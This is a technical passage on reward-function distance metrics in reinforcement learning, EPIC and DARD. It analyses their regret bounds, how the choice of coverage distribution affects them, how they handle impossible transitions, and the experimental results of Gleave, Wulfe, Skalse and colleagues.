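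*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses this theorem to justify a training method. The method learns a range of compromises between two experts with different priorities, such as speed and energy efficiency, and uses EPIC distances to control how far each new reward lies from earlier ones. The paper's regret bound takes α to be at least 2. If D is an equal mixture of two policies' transition distributions, and those distributions don't change over time, α = 2 makes the second term vanish. They do change when an agent starts in one place and travels to another, and the EPIC penalty isn't designed to reduce what is left of that term. EPIC still helped in a simulated running task, where the policies scored 4.97 on a measure of the whole set's quality, compared with 4.02 using the Pearson distance without canonicalization and 3.37 using mean squared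 error. These scores support removing shaping, but they don't test the bound.

Because the second term in Theorem A.16 doesn't contain D_EPIC, the bound can stay positive even at an EPIC distance of zero. Theorem A.18 shows that regret nonetheless goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. If a Lipschitz function has a tall spike, the spike must also be wide, so it shows up in an average over D. In the continuous case, the theorem requires D to have a density above some positive minimum on every triple in the space, including impossible transitions. It also requires that the policies never put positive probability on a single transition, which excludes a robot with a fixed start and fully predictable movements. The theorem gives no rate, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how much regret is possible at a distance of 0.01.

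### A large distance without regret

All of these results are upper bounds, so a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no reward distance can guarantee a large regret in every environment. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. If the rewards don't depend on the action, all policies have the same expected return there, so regret is always zero.

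Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically in every possible environment. In their example, both rewards are zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. The first reward is then 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and a small positive number ε if it moves to s₂, and the second reward has these values swapped. In any environment, the probabilities of staying and moving are fixed, so each use of a₁ in s₁ has a fixed positive expected reward under each function. Both functions therefore rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, weighting earlier uses more heavily. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.76, more than the 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards.

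Skalse and colleagues have a positive and a negative result on the upper bound. The positive one extends Theorem 4.9 from optimal policies to any pair of policies. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most U·‖R₁‖₂·D_EPIC under R₁, where the constant U doesn't depend on the dynamics. This is useful because real training rarely finds an optimal policy. The result assumes that D is a product distribution covering every triple, so it avoids the gap in the original proof. It has no separate K, but U now includes the penalty for covering every triple.

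The negative result concerns regret relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A loss of 5 is minor if that gap is 1,000 and serious if it is 6. Skalse and colleagues therefore want a bound proportional to the gap, and they prove that EPIC doesn't provide one in any environment. They start from two opposite rewards, shrink both, and add the same large term to each. This term changes how reward depends on the next state but not the average reward of any action in any state. It therefore has no effect on any policy's return, yet it makes the EPIC distance between the two rewards almost zero. The two-room example above works in the same way, with the large term on impossible transitions. Where several next states are possible, the term can instead raise the reward for one and lower it for another, so restricting D to possible transitions doesn't remove the problem.

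EPIC is meant to compare rewards for all environments at once, so an evaluator who cares about one known environment gets a weaker guarantee than that environment would allow. This limitation follows from EPIC's purpose and is not a design mistake.

In its place, Skalse and colleagues propose metrics that use the dynamics to remove such terms along with shaping. They prove that these distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, in proportion to the range of returns. Any two distances that give both bounds agree up to constant factors. One way to compute such a distance is to estimate how much reward a fixed policy collects from each state. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this estimation can take about as much work as the policy training that direct comparison is meant to avoid. DARD also uses the dynamics and needs no such estimates, but Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a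 regret bound for it.

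## Experiments that vary the coverage distribution

The regret bounds give little information at the distances that learned rewards usually have, so the practical case for EPIC rests on experiments. The main test of the coverage distribution uses PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to travel around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues collected transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. They used each set of transitions in turn as D and recomputed D_S and D_A from its states and actions.

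They then measured how far four learned rewards were from the ground truth. One came from regression, one from preference learning and two from AIRL (one depending only on the state, the other on the state and action). All four were learned from synthetic data based on the ground-truth reward. The distances below are multiplied by 1,000, so uncorrelated rewards would be about 707 apart.

| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture |
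|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage (hand-written) | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

The four learned rewards keep the same order in every column, and no reward's distance doubles or halves. Gleave and colleagues conclude that EPIC is fairly robust to the choice of D. That holds for the ranking, but the ranking was easy to preserve because the two AIRL rewards are several times further from the ground truth than the other two. The changes in distance are larger than they look. For the state-only AIRL reward, the drop from 572 to 404 means that its correlation with the ground truth rises from 0.35 to 0.67.

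The test also can't separate the effects of D, D_S and D_A on a distance, because all three change together. For the state-only AIRL reward, the change in distance is probably due to D, because s and s′ don't interact in a reward of that form.

EPIC was less sensitive to coverage than the two baselines in the same experiment. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to whole episodes. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches by gradient descent for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward that lies closest to the other. The ratio of the state-only AIRL reward's distance to the preference reward's distance falls from 8 under random coverage to 5 under expert coverage with EPIC, from 22 to 1.5 with ERC, and from 96 to 2 with NPEC. NPEC also gives some distances above 2, although its theoretical maximum is 1, because the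 gradient descent often stops short of the nearest point.

### Mirage, a reward built to fool the measure

Gleave and colleagues wrote the Mirage reward by hand to make these methods fail. It equals the ground truth everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the reward at the true goal. That state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall. The random policy rarely reaches it, and the expert is even less likely to because it is not on the way to the goal.

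Under random coverage, Mirage appears closer to the ground truth than any of the learned rewards. Under expert coverage, its distance is 0.05, the same as EPIC's estimate for the ground truth compared with itself, so EPIC detects no difference. Mirage's distance is large only under the mixture, because the expert's actions take the point around the wall and the random actions move it off the path. ERC and NPEC fail in the same way, with small distances under random and expert coverage and much larger ones under the mixture.

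A rough calculation shows why a rare state has so little effect. Suppose a reward matches the ground truth except for a bonus on a fraction p of the transitions in D. Let h be the size of the bonus in standard deviations of the ground truth, assume the bonus is uncorrelated with the ground truth, and ignore its effect on canonicalization. The correlation is then

1/√(1 + h²p(1 − p)),

and for small p the distance is about (h/2)√p. With a huge bonus of h = 10, the distance (times 1,000) is about 380 if the bonus applies to one transition in a hundred, but only 16 if it applies to one in 100,000. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 transitions for each estimate. At one in 100,000, about seven such samples in ten would contain no affected transition. This may be why their 95% interval for Mirage under random coverage is so wide, from 3 to 35.

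But a policy that is optimal for Mirage goes to the mirage state and stays there. If D gives the area around that state a probability of one in 100,000, the constant K in the regret bound must be at least about 100,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, gives information only about the transitions it visits. Training did reveal the fault in this case, since policies trained on Mirage averaged a ground-truth return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the ground truth. An agent seeking reward will keep returning to a state whose reward is too high once it has found it, but a fixed sample of transitions does not shift toward such states. The mixture covered the mirage because its path happened to pass nearby, and it could miss one placed elsewhere.

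### Deliberately poor distributions

In an appendix, Gleave and colleagues repeat the measurement with four distributions that nobody would recommend.

- **σ** keeps the random policy's states and actions but draws s, a and s′ independently, so most transitions are jumps across the maze.
- **Ind** draws every component of s and s′ from a standard normal distribution and the actions from a uniform one, so even the individual states may be ones the point never occupies.
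- **Jail** confines the random policy to a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away.
- **π_bad** uses a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward | Random policy | σ | Ind | Jail | π_bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
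| Mirage | 17.0 | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The σ condition is the most informative because it leaves D_S and D_A as they were under the random policy. EPIC's averages already included jumps between unconnected states, and σ adds such jumps to the correlation step. The regression reward's distance more than triples, and the preference reward's doubles. Both rewards are neural networks that take s, a and s′ as inputs, and their outputs for jumps are extrapolations. Their distances were small under the random policy, so in this maze their errors on jumps seem to have had little effect on the distance when jumps appeared only in the averages, perhaps because the errors were similar for every starting state.

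The AIRL distances barely change, but this doesn't mean that those rewards handle jumps well. Apart from a shaping term, which EPIC removes, they don't depend on the next state, so a jump gives them no unfamiliar input. Small changes are also harder to see on this scale when the distance is large. The regression reward's squared distance rises by 0.015, and the same rise would move the state-only AIRL reward only from 572 to 585.

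Under Ind, the learned rewards rank in the same order, but their distances from the ground truth differ much less. The state-only AIRL reward is 1.4 times as far from the ground truth as the regression reward, compared with 16 times under the random policy. An evaluator with only one learned reward would see a distance of 398 and probably reject a reward that trains a good policy.

In Gleave and colleagues' results, EPIC's ranking changes under two of the four distributions, although they write that it changes under only one. In Jail, the regression reward drops from first place to third among the learned rewards, behind one of the AIRL rewards. Under π_bad, the two AIRL rewards swap places. The confidence intervals are far too narrow for sampling error to explain either change. NPEC's ranking also changes under two of the distributions, so EPIC is no more robust by this measure. But EPIC's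 mistake under π_bad is milder than NPEC's. EPIC only reverses two rewards that both train poor policies, while NPEC places the state-only AIRL reward ahead of the regression reward.

The Jail result probably arises because the Pearson distance is invariant to scale. The ground truth hardly varies inside such a small square, so even a small error in the network can be larger than the differences it has to match. The regression reward's distance of 705 corresponds to a correlation of almost zero. Wulfe and colleagues ran into a related problem with DARD in the same maze.

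Mirage also gets an almost perfect score under Jail, Ind and π_bad. A single poor coverage distribution can therefore make a good reward score badly and a bad one score well.

### The maze with a moved wall

EPIC distance is meant to be informative about environments other than the one that supplied the data. To test this, Gleave and colleagues moved the maze's wall so that a policy trained in the original maze would run into it. They trained new policies on each reward in both mazes and scored them with the ground-truth reward, but computed the distances using data from the original maze only.

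| Reward | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained on rewards with small distances do well in both mazes, and policies trained on rewards with large distances do badly. The separation is clear, but it covers only two good learned rewards and two bad ones. Among the good rewards, the distance doesn't predict which trains better policies. With the wall moved, policies trained on the preference reward scored higher under the ground truth than policies trained on the ground truth itself. This difference must come from the training, since no policy can score higher under the ground truth than its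 optimal policy.

Gleave and colleagues also evaluated the learned rewards at intermediate points in training, with the mixture as the coverage distribution. Distance and regret fell together, quickly for regression and preference learning and more erratically for AIRL. These evaluations add many data points, but all of them come from the same maze.

Moving the wall is a fairly small change in the dynamics. Most short steps across the floor remain possible, and the new ones are short steps through the place where the wall used to be. A network trained on steps on either side of the old wall has a reasonable chance of getting these right. The test doesn't cover changes that make long jumps possible, the case EPIC's independent draws would prepare for.

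The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards, called generators, did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generators make but fail on those of a policy that starts from scratch. A successful generator moves much like the expert, so if they are right, the distances under expert coverage should be small. They are instead 520 and 930, and the second corresponds to a correlation of −0.73. A generator can apparently perform well alongside a reward that disagrees with the ground truth even on the expert's transitions.

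The link between distance and performance is weaker among rewards that are all fairly close to the ground truth. In the experiments with machine-written rewards, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tracked 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task over five rounds of revision. The revisions improved the trained policies, but the distance to the benchmark's reward fell significantly in one combination and rose in ten. Predicting performance from distance was much easier in PointMaze because it included both nearly correct and badly wrong rewards.

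### Choosing samples when EPIC is a training objective

Some later work minimizes or controls EPIC distances inside a learning algorithm. The choice of samples then affects both what the algorithm learns and its later evaluation.

Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, used EPIC to choose among skills that a robot had learned without a task. Each skill has a numerical code, and a network trained with the skills scores how well a transition fits a given code. That score serves as the skill's reward function. When a new task arrives with a known reward, the method searches for the code whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance to it, without running trials in the environment. In a block-pushing task, the chosen skills scored 80.2 before any further training, compared with 51.5 for skills picked at random and 75.4 when the same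 search tested skills in the environment.

They drew states uniformly within the known limits of the robot's workspace for both steps of EPIC, using 1,024 samples for canonicalization. They sampled start and end states independently, so most of the sampled transitions were impossible. They also reported an ablation of this choice.

| States for the correlation | States for canonicalization | Score of chosen skill |
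|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the workspace | Uniform over the workspace | 20.3 |
| Uniform over the workspace | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 16.3 |
| Uniform over the workspace | Correlation samples plus noise (variance 1) | 21.2 |
| Uniform over the workspace | Correlation samples plus noise (variance 0.1) | 21.0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Correlation samples plus noise (variance 1) | 5.9 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Correlation samples plus noise (variance 0.1) | 2.9 |

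Restricting the canonicalization samples to a small region lowered the score by about a fifth. Restricting the correlation samples lowered it by at least 70%, but the canonicalization samples in those cases were noisy copies of the correlation samples, so they changed too. Adeniji and colleagues attribute these drops to poor coverage of the states. When the correlation samples had full coverage, switching between uniform and noisy canonicalization samples changed the score by less than one point.

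They also ran into the rare-state problem. On a flat plane scaled to a unit square, they replaced a smooth reward with one given only within a certain distance of the goal. At a distance of 0.03, the EPIC values were largely useless for telling skills apart, but at 0.07 they became informative. A circle of radius 0.03 covers 0.3% of the square, and one of radius 0.07 covers 1.5%, so uniform sampling can produce very few states close enough to the goal to receive the reward.

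*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* canonicalizes rewards using 512 states, next states and actions drawn independently from uniform distributions, and computes the correlation on batches of 128 from the data that its earlier policies collected. This gives a broad D_S and a D restricted to transitions that happened, in line with the advice of Gleave and colleagues. The weakness is that the earlier data may not cover the new policy's behavior, because each new reward is meant to produce a policy that behaves differently from the earlier ones. The paper's ablations vary the distance measure and the training scheme but not the sampling, so they don't show whether limited coverage affects the results.

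In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward on videos of robot tasks by minimizing its EPIC distance to a count of completed subtasks. They used the same demonstration data for D and D_S, with eight extra samples per state for canonicalization. Their reward depends only on the state the robot arrives in, so only the choice of D matters. Adding unsuccessful attempts to the expert demonstrations improved the agents trained on the reward. Kim and colleagues credit the wider coverage of states, but the unsuccessful attempts also added training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

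Their results also suggest that an EPIC distance threshold from one task may not apply to another. On a simulated task of pushing an object, with coverage from a policy trained on expert demonstrations, their learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.54 from the benchmark's hand-written reward, yet agents trained on it did better than agents trained on the hand-written one. In PointMaze, policies trained on a learned reward with a distance of 0.52 under expert coverage failed.

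## Impossible transitions and DARD's use of a transition model

EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over start and end states drawn independently, but in most environments very few of those pairs can occur as transitions. On a 10 × 10 grid, only 360 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of cells (3.6%) are neighbours. Nyanhongo and colleagues count fewer than 400 possible transitions on this grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, the share of neighbouring pairs falls to about 1%.

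When states are drawn independently, plausible transitions become much rarer as the number of moving objects grows. Wulfe and colleagues use Bouncing Balls, a simulation in which an agent steers to a goal while other balls move around it. An independent draw of the next state gives every ball a new position and velocity at once. If each of four balls has a 1 in 100 chance of making a plausible move, the chance that all four do so in the same draw is 1 in 100 million.

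The formula for a hand-written reward specifies its value on impossible transitions. A learned reward also outputs a value for them, but its training data contain only transitions that happened. Many networks fit those data equally well but give different values on other transitions, and which network training produces depends on the architecture, the input features and the random initial weights. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, a transition unlike anything in the robot's experience.

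A learned reward can be nearly correct on real steps and still have large errors on impossible jumps. Suppose a learned reward for the 10-metre corridor equals the true reward plus 0.1 × (x′ − x)². Real steps cover at most 0.1 metres, so the error on them never exceeds 0.001, but on a 5-metre jump it is 2.5. With a uniform D_S, the error in the average m(x) is 2.5 larger at the ends of the corridor than in the middle, and EPIC adds this error to the rewards of real steps as a false potential. At γ = 0.9, the error in the canonicalized reward for standing still varies by 0.25 along the corridor, which is 250 times the largest error on any real step. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave their Bouncing Balls reward networks inputs of this kind, including squared differences between positions in s and s′.

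### Should a reward distance count them?

Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions when comparing rewards because some of them may become possible in deployment, where a reward that is wrong on them could do harm. In their setting, an evaluator typically knows the states, the actions and the discount factor, but can only observe the dynamics by interacting with the environment.

Wulfe and colleagues concede that if nothing is known about the dynamics, two rewards that differ only on unfamiliar transitions "could justifiably be regarded as different". But they argue that in many physical settings the dynamics are unlikely to change much between training and deployment, and that a learned reward's values on impossible transitions are too unreliable to be worth comparing.

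The disagreement is mostly about what changes in deployment. A moved wall makes new short steps possible, and a wet floor changes where a short step ends, but neither lets a robot jump 5 metres. The case for scoring jumps is stronger in software, where a game designer can add a teleporter. Even then, EPIC is a poor way to find errors in the rewards for jumps, because its averages spread those errors over the canonicalized rewards of ordinary steps. An evaluator who sees a large distance can't tell whether jumps or ordinary steps caused it.

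Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution, where EPIC's cancellation doesn't depend on them. An evaluator who knows the deployment environment's dynamics can also use them directly. Skalse and colleagues make this point about their own distances, and it applies to DARD too.

### DARD's formula

DARD replaces the independent draws with a transition model T, a known or learned rule that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Its canonicalized reward is

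C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

The action A comes from D_A. S′ comes from T given s and A, so the robot could have reached it from s. S″ comes from T given s′ and A, so the robot could reach it next.

DARD's formula doesn't use the state distribution D_S, although Wulfe and colleagues' definition still mentions it. The coverage distribution therefore supplies the transitions to compare and also determines where the reference rewards are taken, since these all lie within a step or two of those transitions. For D_A, Wulfe and colleagues recommend covering the possible actions densely, because a policy in training may try almost any of them.

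Rewards that depend only on the state the robot arrives in show how local the comparison is. If R = g(s′), two of the terms cancel and the formula reduces to

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = g(s′) − E[g(S′)].

DARD takes the reward for arriving at s′ and subtracts the average reward over the places the robot could have gone instead, whereas EPIC subtracts a single overall average. When neighbouring states have nearly equal rewards, DARD's subtraction leaves little to compare, so DARD has trouble with smooth reward functions.

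To see that shaping cancels, replace R with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and collect what Φ adds to each term.

| Term of C_T | What Φ contributes |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′) |
| − E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| − γE[R(S′, A, S″)] | γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)] |

The contributions add up to zero as long as S′ has the same distribution in both places where it appears, and so does S″. T doesn't have to be correct, so even a model whose predictions are badly wrong removes shaping completely.

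EPIC is the special case of DARD that uses one such nonsensical transition model. If T ignores the state and the action and always returns a fresh draw from D_S, the robot could land anywhere, whatever it does, and DARD's formula becomes EPIC's, term by term.

### Why the last term can't be dropped

EPIC's last term is a constant that has no effect on the distance, but DARD's last term must cancel the γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γE[Φ(S′)] left by the first three rows of the table. The first part of this expression depends on s′ and the second on s, so only a term that varies with both can cancel it.

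Wulfe and colleagues illustrate the method with a step from s = 1 to s′ = 2 on a line where each move covers up to 1 unit in either direction. If a reward of zero everywhere is shaped with Φ(x) = x², γ is 0.9 and actions are uniform, the shaped reward for this step is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. The next two terms add −0.09 and −0.2, leaving 2.31, which the last term cancels. For a transition that stays at 1, the first three terms sum to −0.12, so the last term must be 0.12. DARD must therefore compute the last term separately for every transition, which makes it slower than EPIC for a given number of samples.

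The last term also reintroduces impossible transitions. It uses the reward for going from S′, a successor of s, to S″, a successor of s′, although the model never predicted S″ from S′. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that these transitions are "not perfectly in-distribution" but point out that they are much closer to realizable than EPIC's.

On the line, S′ lies between 0 and 2 and S″ between 1 and 3. If the moves to S′ and S″ are u and v, the distance from S′ to S″ is 1 + v − u. The robot can cover that in one move only if v is at most u, which happens half the time when the moves are independent and uniform. On the grid, for a step to the right away from the edges, 9 of the 16 combinations of moves give a feasible transition, compared with 3.6% of EPIC's pairs. DARD's infeasible pairs are also less extreme. Its jumps on the line are at most 3 units, however long the line is, while EPIC's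 can be as long as the line.

In Wulfe and colleagues' definition, a single action A produces both S′ and S″. On the line, S″ is therefore always 1 unit to the right of S′, so every pair is feasible. The sampling formula in their appendix, which describes how they computed DARD in their experiments, instead draws separate actions for S′ and S″ and averages over all combinations, so half the pairs are infeasible. Both versions remove shaping, because Φ's contribution depends only on the separate distributions of S′ and S″, but they can give different values for other parts of the reward.

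A feasible pair of states isn't necessarily a possible transition, because a transition includes the action. With a shared action of −0.5, the last term evaluates the reward for moving 1 unit right while pushing half a unit left. In both versions, the action and the movement differ by 1 − u, or 1 unit on average. On the grid, only one triple in four is possible, whether or not the two moves share an action. Sharing the action helps when the reward depends only on s and s′, but it doesn't make the action match the movement.

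### What canonicalization with the last term does to a reward

Skalse and colleagues criticize DARD in an appendix to *STARC*. Potential shaping adds a function of s′ and a function of s, but DARD's last term depends on s and s′ jointly. C_T(R) is therefore generally not a shaped version of R, whereas EPIC's C(R) always is. They say it is unclear whether R and C_T(R) rank policies in the same way, or whether two rewards with the same canonicalized form must be equivalent. They also note that canonicalizing a second time can change the result, and that Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound.

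In a simple example, a robot on a 20-metre circular track chooses an action a between −1 and 1 and moves exactly a metres. Its reward is 10 for every metre of clockwise progress, minus a penalty for effort. The clockwise distance from s to s′ is d, so d = a on every possible transition. One engineer uses the square of the action as the penalty, and another uses the square of the distance moved. A third reward uses ten times the squared distance. With γ = 0.9, uniform actions and D restricted to possible transitions, DARD with the true transition model gives the following results.

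| Reward | Best action | C_T(R) on possible transitions, up to a constant | DARD distance from the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10d − a² | 1 | a − a² | 0 |
| 10d − d² | 1 | a − 0.1a² | 0.21 |
| 10d − 10d² | 0.5 | a − a² | 0 |

DARD assigns a positive distance to the first two rewards, although they are identical on every transition the robot can make. It assigns distance 0 to the first and third, whose optimal policies differ. Under the first reward, the third reward's optimal policy gets 42.5 less return than the best policy, about a fifth of the gap between the best and worst policies. So when D is restricted to possible transitions, a regret bound that goes to zero with the DARD distance cannot hold in general, even with a perfect transition model.

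The last term causes both errors. S′ and S″ are on average as far apart as s and s′, so subtracting γR(S′, A, S″) removes 90% of any reward for progress and, apart from a constant, 90% of any penalty for distance. A penalty for the action keeps its full weight, because the action in the last term does not depend on a. The first reward has a best action of 1, but its canonicalized form is a − a², which has a best action of 0.5. Canonicalizing that form again gives 0.1a − a², with a best action of 0.05.

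EPIC gives the correct distances in this example, 0 and 0.21, but partly because the track is circular. Every position on the track is alike, so the average over random jumps is the same everywhere and doesn't distort the distances. On a straight 10-metre track, ignoring the ends, the EPIC distance between the first two rewards is 0.39, while the DARD distance is still 0.21.

There is a way to use the dynamics without the last term. After the first three terms, the potentials of S′ and S″ are still uncancelled. One could cancel them with rewards for steps the robot can take from those states, which would leave potentials one step further on, multiplied by another factor of γ. Continuing forever gives

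R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(x) is the expected return from x when the robot chooses its actions from D_A. This is ordinary potential shaping with V as the potential, and with a correct model it uses only possible transitions. On the circular track it gives the correct distance of 0 between the first two rewards and 0.21 between the first and third.

Skalse and colleagues' canonicalization uses V for any fixed policy and then averages the result over the next states that T allows. DARD does not do this averaging, and it avoids estimating V by stopping after one step and connecting S′ to S″ with a direct transition.

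### Proposition 8 and the claim it bears on

Skalse and colleagues show in Proposition 8 that, in some environments, two rewards that rank all policies identically have a positive DARD distance. This contradicts Wulfe and colleagues' claim that DARD, given the true transition model, correctly identifies two rewards as equivalent if they are equivalent on all realizable transitions.

Their environment has three states and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Either action moves the agent from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₃ and from s₃ back to s₁. The two reward functions are both zero on possible transitions. On impossible ones, the first gives 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second does the reverse. Every policy earns zero under both reward functions, but with uniform distributions and γ = 0.9 the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the maximum.

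That result depends on how *STARC* defines DARD. In its definition, the correlation step also draws s and s′ independently, so two thirds of the compared transitions are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues instead compare rewards on transitions drawn from a joint coverage distribution, which in their experiments comes from policies acting in the environment. With that choice, both canonicalized rewards in the cycle are zero on every compared transition, and the correlation is undefined. The last term then uses only rewards for possible transitions, because the successors of consecutive states in the cycle are themselves consecutive.

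The construction therefore mainly shows what happens when an evaluator compares rewards on impossible transitions, which can be avoided. The objection behind it is still right, because on the circular track, where D contains only possible transitions and the model is exact, DARD still distinguishes two rewards that agree on every transition in D. Wulfe and colleagues' claim holds only if the rewards also agree on the transitions in the last term, or differ there in a way that doesn't affect the correlation.

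### When the transition model is wrong

Wulfe and colleagues also work through what happens when T makes mistakes. They sort the cases by how the two rewards are related.

| Relation between the rewards | Error in the model | Possible effect on DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent on all transitions, including impossible ones | Any | None, the distance stays 0 |
| Equivalent on all possible transitions but not on impossible ones | It predicts next states that can't occur | DARD judges them different |
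| Different on some possible transitions | It never predicts the next states where they differ | DARD judges them equivalent |

The first row follows from the invariance proof, which requires no assumption about T. This result is reassuring about shaping but has little bearing on learned rewards, which are rarely equivalent to their target on every transition.

The second kind of error causes a milder form of EPIC's problem. If the model predicts that the robot will pass through a table, DARD evaluates the learned reward on a transition absent from the reward's training data. The effect depends on how far the prediction is from that data. A position error of a few millimetres is usually harmless, unless the reward changes abruptly there, for instance at the edge of a goal region.

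The third kind is more dangerous because it can hide a difference between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues describe a transition model learned from driving data. Collisions are rare in such data, so the model might never predict one. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions could then look equivalent, even though that difference may matter most.

DARD can still detect the difference if the comparison data contain collisions, because it computes the first term, R(s, a, s′), directly on transitions in the data, without using the transition model. Wulfe and colleagues conclude that the coverage distribution needs to be comprehensive. But a few collisions would not be enough, for the same reason that the rarely visited mirage state barely affected EPIC's distance.

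The difference between the two rewards is easier to detect with a transition model that does predict collisions. The average over S′ then includes the collision penalty whenever some available action would cause a crash, so the rewards differ on near misses as well as on crashes, and near misses are much more common in driving data. Before relying on a learned model, an evaluator can check whether it predicts crashes from states where a single action would cause one.

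## Experiments with learned rewards: where DARD helps and where it fails

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated tasks, mostly on rewards learned by neural networks. In Bouncing Balls, the agent earns a reward when it gets close enough to the goal, after which both jump to new random positions. In Reacher, a robotic arm moves its tip to a target. The ground-truth reward there combines a bonus for reaching the target with penalties for distance from it and for large actions.

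They compared six rewards in each task.

- **Ground truth** is the task's own reward, as just described.
- **Shaped** adds potential shaping to the ground truth, based on the distance to the goal.
- **Feasibility** equals Shaped on transitions that the dynamics allow. On all others it returns random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- **Regress** is a network fitted to Shaped by regression on real transitions.
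- **Regress OOD** (out of distribution) is a network fitted in the same way, but on start states paired with random actions and next states from the dataset. EPIC forms the transitions for its averages in this way too.
- **Pref** is a network fitted to preferences between short trajectory segments, with labels computed from the ground-truth return.

The coverage distribution came from either a policy that takes random actions or a trained expert. Wulfe and colleagues ran the procedure five times, each time collecting new data and training new rewards and policies. Their standard errors therefore include the variation between training runs, whereas Gleave and colleagues computed their confidence intervals for EPIC by resampling a single dataset.

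The tables give distances from the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000. "Pearson" is the Pearson distance without canonicalization, and "return" is the average ground-truth return of policies trained on each reward. These are the results for Bouncing Balls.

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Pearson, random | Pearson, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
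| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 642 | 602 | 12.0 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 642 | 601 | 642 | 602 | 12.2 |
| Regress OOD | 12.3 | 9.63 | 14.4 | 6.20 | 642 | 602 | 11.9 |
| Regress | 28.4 | 12.7 | 690 | 613 | 642 | 602 | 12.0 |
| Pref | 110 | 60.0 | 697 | 650 | 668 | 639 | 10.8 |

And these are the results for Reacher.

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Pearson, random | Pearson, expert | Return |
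|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 369 | 88.9 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 529 | 221 | 368 | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Regress OOD | 30.9 | 130 | 27.3 | 60.8 | 370 | 105 | 80.4 |
| Regress | 49.7 | 184 | 182 | 175 | 371 | 112 | 82.3 |
| Pref | 63.5 | 251 | 165 | 170 | 370 | 136 | 32.8 |

Of these rewards, only Pref in Reacher produces clearly bad policies when used for training. In Bouncing Balls, training on the ground truth produces the worst policies, probably because it gives an agent no guidance until the agent happens to reach the goal. The returns in that task are therefore weak evidence of which rewards are close to the ground truth.

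### A reward that returns noise on impossible transitions

The Feasibility reward is a sanity check. On every transition that can happen, it differs from the ground truth only by shaping, so the two have the same optimal policies as long as the dynamics stay fixed. Yet in Bouncing Balls under random coverage, the EPIC distance between them is 642, the same as the plain Pearson distance.

EPIC estimates the potential of a state by averaging the rewards of 32,768 random jumps, nearly all of them impossible. Feasibility returns independent noise for those jumps, and the average of that many noise values has a standard deviation of only about 0.006. EPIC therefore barely changes Feasibility and does not remove its shaping. If the goal bonus depends only on the state the agent arrives in, canonicalization also changes the ground truth by at most a constant, so the EPIC distance is roughly the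 Pearson distance between the original rewards.

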